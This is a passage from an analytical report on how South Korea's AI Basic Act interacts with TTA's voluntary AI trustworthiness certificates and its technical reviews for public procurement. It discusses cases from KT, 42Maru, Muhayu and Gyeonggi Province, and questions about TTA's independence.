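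A business that follows TTA's guide may therefore still not comply with Article 34. For three parts of user protection (data collection, user feedback and users' rights), the main text of the operator guideline cites NIST and the EU but no TTA requirement. The decree also imposes duties that a handbook for developers would not normally cover, such as publishing the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system. The ministry notes that TTA's items are voluntary and differ in nature from its own self-check questions.

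Under Article 34(3) of the Act, a business meets its duties if it has taken equivalent measures under another law, in the cases that the decree lists. TTA's guide is not a law, so following it does not qualify.

TTA's guide can still save a business a good deal of work, because the ministry lets businesses cite existing documents in their compliance files instead of writing new ones. A company that has kept good records under the guide could probably reuse many of them and then add what is missing on feedback and users' rights.

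The guideline is less clear about outside checks. In one passage, the ministry writes that businesses above an unspecified size must ensure objectivity through either an assessment by an independent internal unit or verification and certification by an independent outside body. In a later passage, it writes only that businesses can consider outside verification. The first passage cannot create a legal duty, because the guideline is non-binding and Article 30 provides only that businesses should try to obtain certification.

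The ministry may have considered a stronger role for certification. Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on obligations of high-impact artificial intelligence providers*, which covers an earlier stage of the guideline, lists "certification for reliability" among the obligations, but Digital Policy Alert's summary of the January 2026 release does not. Both summaries are short, so the difference is weak evidence of a change. In the current guideline, a large company can choose an independent internal assessment instead of an outside certificate, and the ministry does not direct companies that want a certificate to TTA.

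## What TTA's certificates and technical reviews show

No rule requires companies to go to TTA, but some companies and public bodies do. One reason is the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT), TTA's voluntary certificate for AI systems and for organisations that use them. Since July 2026, suppliers to the state have had another reason, because TTA carries out the technical review for the product confirmation. This document states that a product or service uses AI, which helps its supplier in public procurement.

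### How CAT works

Organisations apply to TTA, which assesses their AI against a set of trust criteria and grants a certificate if the AI passes. Certificate holders include start-ups, a large telecommunications company and a provincial government.

CAT was running by November 2024, when the start-up 42Maru announced the first certificate for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Asia Business Daily reported that TTA evaluated the model, LLM42, against 11 requirements, including accountability, safety, transparency and respect for diversity. It is unclear how these relate to the 15 requirements in TTA's development guide.

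The language-technology company Muhayu obtained an early certificate, CAT 1.0, for Monster, a service that interviews job applicants. Hiring is one of the Act's high-impact areas. Monster analyses applicants' answers, attitude and communication skills in real time, generates follow-up questions and gives the employer an assessment. According to Venture Square's *Muhayu 'Monster' acquires AI reliability check and certification 1.0*, CAT covers a system's risk management and governance, and attributes such as security, explainability, fairness and robustness.

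CAT covers fairness, which the ministry's self-check questions for high-impact AI leave out, so in this respect it is broader than the official guideline. But it is unclear how TTA examined fairness. It could have compared Monster's scores for men and women, which would test the product itself, or read Muhayu's policy on bias, which would mostly test the company's paperwork.

The certificate is also narrower than a customer might assume, because it covers only Monster. Muhayu sells a second hiring product, Prism, which evaluates more than 1.2 million written applications a year. About 700 companies use one or both products.

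It is unclear what TTA charges for CAT, how long a certificate lasts, which documents an applicant must submit, or what version 2.0 changed. A company would need to get this information from TTA before deciding whether to apply.

Press reports differ on whether CAT is a public scheme. The Asia Business Daily and Venture Square say the ministry jointly operates it, while Yun (2026), in *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’*, calls it private and self-regulatory. Both descriptions have some basis, since the ministry supervises TTA but certification is voluntary.

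The label has commercial value. 42Maru also holds AI-MASTER, a rival certificate that the Korea Artificial Intelligence Industry Association developed with companies including Suresoft Tech. Venture Square's *FortiTumaru 'LLM42', AI-MASTER Certification Acquired* presents 42Maru as the first company with certificates from both the public and private sectors, treating CAT as the public certificate.

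### KT's language model

On 8 July 2026 the telecommunications company KT announced that its language model, Mideum K 2.5 Pro, had received CAT 2.0 from TTA. The model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. KT keeps it closed and offers it only to businesses, to automate work, serve customers and run internal operations.

An earlier model, Mideum K 2.0 Base, already had a CAT certificate, so KT presents the new one as the first time in Korea that models from the same series have passed in succession. Yun's headline calls this "continuous verification", and the article cites unnamed analysts who credit KT with going beyond one-off certification. That credit is generous, because TTA assessed two models at two points in time, and neither assessment amounts to monitoring a model in use. The second assessment is still useful, since a new model can behave quite differently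 from the one it replaces.

Yun also reports that the model completed about 87% of the tasks in a benchmark that tests work with real systems, and that it beat comparable models from Alibaba and Naver on a general index of ability. Yun does not link these performance results to TTA's assessment. The article does not include the criteria the model met or TTA's test methods, so a bank considering buying the model would learn little more than that it passed.

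Yun's article does not mention the AI Basic Act, and a certificate for this kind of model could hardly establish compliance with it. The model becomes part of a high-impact system only when someone uses it in a listed area, such as assessing loans. Whether a service built on it meets Article 34 depends on how the service handles explanations, complaints and human oversight.

The safety duties in Article 32 almost certainly do not apply to the model either. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model trains on. KT would have needed about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with 32 billion parameters, far more than a model of this size is normally trained on.

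### Gyeonggi's governance system

The certificate that TTA announced on 15 May 2026 covers how the Gyeonggi Provincial Government manages its use of AI. DigitalToday reported that it was the first in CAT's governance category. In Gyeonggi, the governor has final responsibility, a provincial AI committee deliberates and advises, an AI bureau manages and coordinates, and individual departments use AI in administration and public services.

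TTA reviewed five areas: decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance, and risk management. Its criteria came from ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI. That standard offers guidance to an organisation's leaders, not requirements for auditors to check like those in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. TTA must therefore have decided for itself what would count as a pass.

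The certificate is evidence that Gyeonggi has people and procedures for weighing AI risks, not that any particular AI system works properly. If the province bought software to check who qualifies for a benefit, which could well be high-impact AI, the certificate would not show that the software judges applicants correctly. Although compliance was one of the five areas, DigitalToday's report does not mention the AI Basic Act. The certificate also would not give Gyeonggi the preference in Article 30, which benefits suppliers of certified products.

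The ministry's agency NIA runs a separate mark for organisations that follow AI ethics. It began the scheme in 2024 and opened it to public bodies in 2026, according to HuffPost Korea's *공공기관에서 AI가 만든 결과물 검증 책임은 사람에게* (2026). The Korea Institute for Advancement of Technology, a public body, adopted five ethical principles in September 2026 and announced on 23 October that it had the mark. It had also trained all its staff and written rules on personal data and on checking AI output. The few weeks between adopting the principles and announcing the mark were too short to find out whether people follow the rules.

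Gyeonggi's arrangements may be much more mature, but the announcement of its certificate also contains no results, such as a project the committee stopped or changed.

### Uptake without a pass rate

The cases are good evidence that organisations want the certificate and that TTA has extended it from models and services to whole organisations, but poor evidence of how hard it is to get. TTA and successful applicants have more reason to announce certificates than anyone has to announce refusals. It is unclear how many certificates TTA has issued, refused or withdrawn. Fifty certificates from 200 applications would suggest a demanding assessment, while fifty from 51 would suggest that nearly everyone passes, perhaps after some help.

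Announcements do not show whether CAT reduces harm. Testing that would require comparing errors or complaints for certified and uncertified products of the same kind, such as interview software. Even that comparison could mislead, because careful companies are probably more likely to apply, and their products might do better even without the certificate. It is unclear whether anyone outside TTA has attempted such an evaluation.

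### TTA's other AI tests

TTA also sells narrower services. In July 2025 it began testing the security of AI models at every stage from design and data collection to operation and reporting the results to customers, according to MLex's *South Korean technology association begins AI model security-testing service* (2025). The report may be more useful to an engineer than a certificate because it can describe weaknesses as well as record a pass.

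In August 2026, TTA added a certificate for AI in manufacturing. It grew out of a Ministry of SMEs and Startups project on regional manufacturing data, according to *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행* (홍, 2026). TTA drew the criteria from international standards on data quality, AI testing and manufacturing systems, and checks the whole process from collecting factory data to running the finished product. Much factory AI falls outside the Act's high-impact areas, so the certificate has more to do with quality than with the Act.

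TTA reorganised in 2026 to do more of this work. DigitalToday reported that it replaced its communications, AI and software divisions with four institutes. The AI Foundational Technology Institute certifies the trustworthiness of models and services, including AI agents and AI in physical machines. It also measures the performance of Korean AI chips and data centres.

### The product confirmation

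TTA's most direct work under the Act concerns public purchasing. Under Article 16(3), state bodies are to consider AI products and services first when they buy goods or commission services, and the decree sets out which products qualify. According to Shin & Kim, Article 15(4) of the May 2026 draft decree covered products that KOSA confirmed as using AI and any others the ministry added by notice.

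A supplier applies to KOSA, and TTA does the technical review. The process takes at most 45 days, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 공공조달 문턱 낮아졌지만* (2026). Shin & Kim's summary of the draft provision mentions KOSA but not TTA, so TTA's role is presumably set by a more detailed rule or an arrangement between the two bodies.

42Maru went through this process in September 2026 with two products. LLM42 v1.1 is a small language model for organisations that keep their networks off the internet. RAG42 v1.3 searches an organisation's own documents and passes the relevant evidence to a language model. TTA reviewed the documents, saw a demonstration and did a technical review on site. It checked that the AI processing ran and produced output, and that the product worked with connected systems, according to ZDNet Korea's *포티투마루, 정부 공인 AI 제품·서비스로 공공 진출 탄력* (2026).

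These checks suit their purpose, because suppliers will be tempted to call ordinary software AI once AI products get an advantage, and a demonstration can expose some of these false claims. But a product could presumably pass and still give wrong answers fairly often. RAG42 also controls who may see each document and keeps search logs. Both features matter a great deal in a government office, but ZDNet Korea does not list either among the things TTA checked.

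A confirmation brings several advantages:

- In some assessments of bidders, the product gets 1.5 extra technical points. If the pass mark were 85, a product with 84 points would pass with 85.5.
- Contracts that the state signs with several suppliers of similar products now require competition between at least two companies instead of three.
- Suppliers of commercial software on unit-price contracts, which fix a price for public buyers in advance, face an easier rule on past deliveries.

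The last two should help young companies that have few competitors and few past sales. They also leave public buyers with less choice and a shorter track record to judge, so buyers have more need to know what the confirmation covers. In principle, the preference does not extend to defence procurement, although defence is one of 42Maru's intended markets for LLM42.

| | CAT | Product confirmation |
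|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary scheme of the kind Article 30 supports | Article 16(3) of the Act and the decree |
| What TTA checks | Trust criteria such as safety, transparency and accountability, or an organisation's governance | Whether the AI runs, produces output and works with connected systems |
| Who decides | TTA | KOSA, after TTA's technical review |
| What the holder gains | A mark of trust and, for high-impact products, a possible preference under Article 30 | First consideration by public bodies and easier entry to some contracts |
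| Compliance with the Act's duties | Not established | Not established |

Suppliers have an interest in blurring the difference. When 42Maru announced its confirmations, its chief executive, Kim Dong-hwan, mentioned them alongside what Kim called Korea's first AI trustworthiness certification and spoke of the company's verified quality and trustworthiness. The 2024 announcement had claimed only the first certificate for a large language model. A purchasing officer could easily conclude that TTA had found version 1.1 of LLM42 trustworthy in September 2026, but the review that month checked whether it worked as AI. It is unclear whether the older CAT certificate covers version 1.1.

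### Bang Seok-ho's objections

Bang Seok-ho, a lawyer who heads the AI industry centre at the law firm Lin, warned companies about this confusion at a seminar on 17 September 2026. He said that confirmation is entirely different in nature from the verification mentioned in the law, and that it does not guarantee that AI is safe or trustworthy. In procurement, a confirmation replaces some technical requirements or delivery records. Lin co-hosted the seminar and advises companies on these matters, so it benefits if they worry about their contracts, but the checks on 42Maru's products support what Bang said.

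Bang also argued that one-off acceptance does not suit AI. A public body normally inspects a product, accepts it and closes the purchase, but an AI product's data and models keep changing afterwards. Bang wants contracts to specify who pays for updates and who is liable if an update opens a security hole. The state's scheme for designating innovative products has the same problem, because it requires a prototype that works in real conditions and so judges maturity at the time of delivery.

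Bang's point holds for many products, but not all AI keeps learning by itself. A language model on a closed network stays the same until someone installs a new version, and a confirmation for a numbered version at least identifies what TTA reviewed. RAG42 is a better example of Bang's point because its answers can change whenever an office adds a document, even if nobody changes the software.

A certifier can account for changes to a certified system by setting an expiry date, repeating its checks and defining which changes require a new assessment. Certificates for management systems under ISO standards usually last three years, with a check every year. It is unclear whether TTA has such rules for CAT or the confirmation. KT's second certificate shows that a company can return to TTA with a new model, but doesn't show whether it must. Until TTA's rules are clear, a buyer would be wise to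 ask for the date and version of any certificate and to require retesting in the contract.

### TTA's independence

TTA helped write Korea's criteria for trustworthy AI and now charges companies for AI trustworthiness assessments. These roles give it expertise that a newcomer would lack, but also reasons to want more certification and to keep applicants satisfied.

TTA argued for certification early. *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs* (Shin, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) compared four international schemes, stressed their importance for safety and trust, and proposed ways to promote them. Four of the five authors worked on TTA's AI trustworthiness verification team, and the ministry helped fund the study. The paper also found that companies seek certification to set their products apart in the market, which fits how KT and 42Maru advertise theirs. A certifier's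 customers are therefore paying for something they hope to use in sales.

TTA's targets reflect this relationship. In January 2026 it reported a customer satisfaction score of 87.2, up from 83.7 a year earlier, and promised simpler application documents, according to DigitalToday (2026). The improvements it listed, such as a hotline and a single application channel in place of seven, concern convenience and don't suggest lenient assessment. But TTA's customers are the applicants, not the people Monster interviews, who have more at stake in a strict assessment.

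TTA is also close to the government. Its chairman, Son Seung-hyun, has called it a policy partner of the government and a "Global Rule-Setter". FIDO Alliance's *Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA)* lists making small and medium-sized companies more competitive among TTA's tasks. An assessor with that task may find it awkward to fail a promising start-up. KOSA has a similar conflict over the confirmation because it represents the industry whose products it confirms.

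There are some safeguards, since the staff who assess a product do not write TTA's group standards alone. Lee and Kim's *TTA 인공지능 기반기술 프로젝트그룹 표준화 동향 및 전략* reports that eight technical committees and 56 project groups develop those standards, and a standards assembly adopts them twice a year. Other standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI, also publish standards and certify companies. Combining the two roles is defensible if the certifying staff are separate from those who write the criteria and sell the service, and if outsiders can check their decisions.

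It is unclear how far TTA separates these roles for CAT or whether an outside body has accredited the scheme. None of the known cases suggests that TTA passed a product it should have failed, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such a case because the announcements include the verdict but not the evidence. TTA could remove much of the doubt by publishing its refusal rate and a short report on each certificate, listing the version it assessed and the tests it ran.
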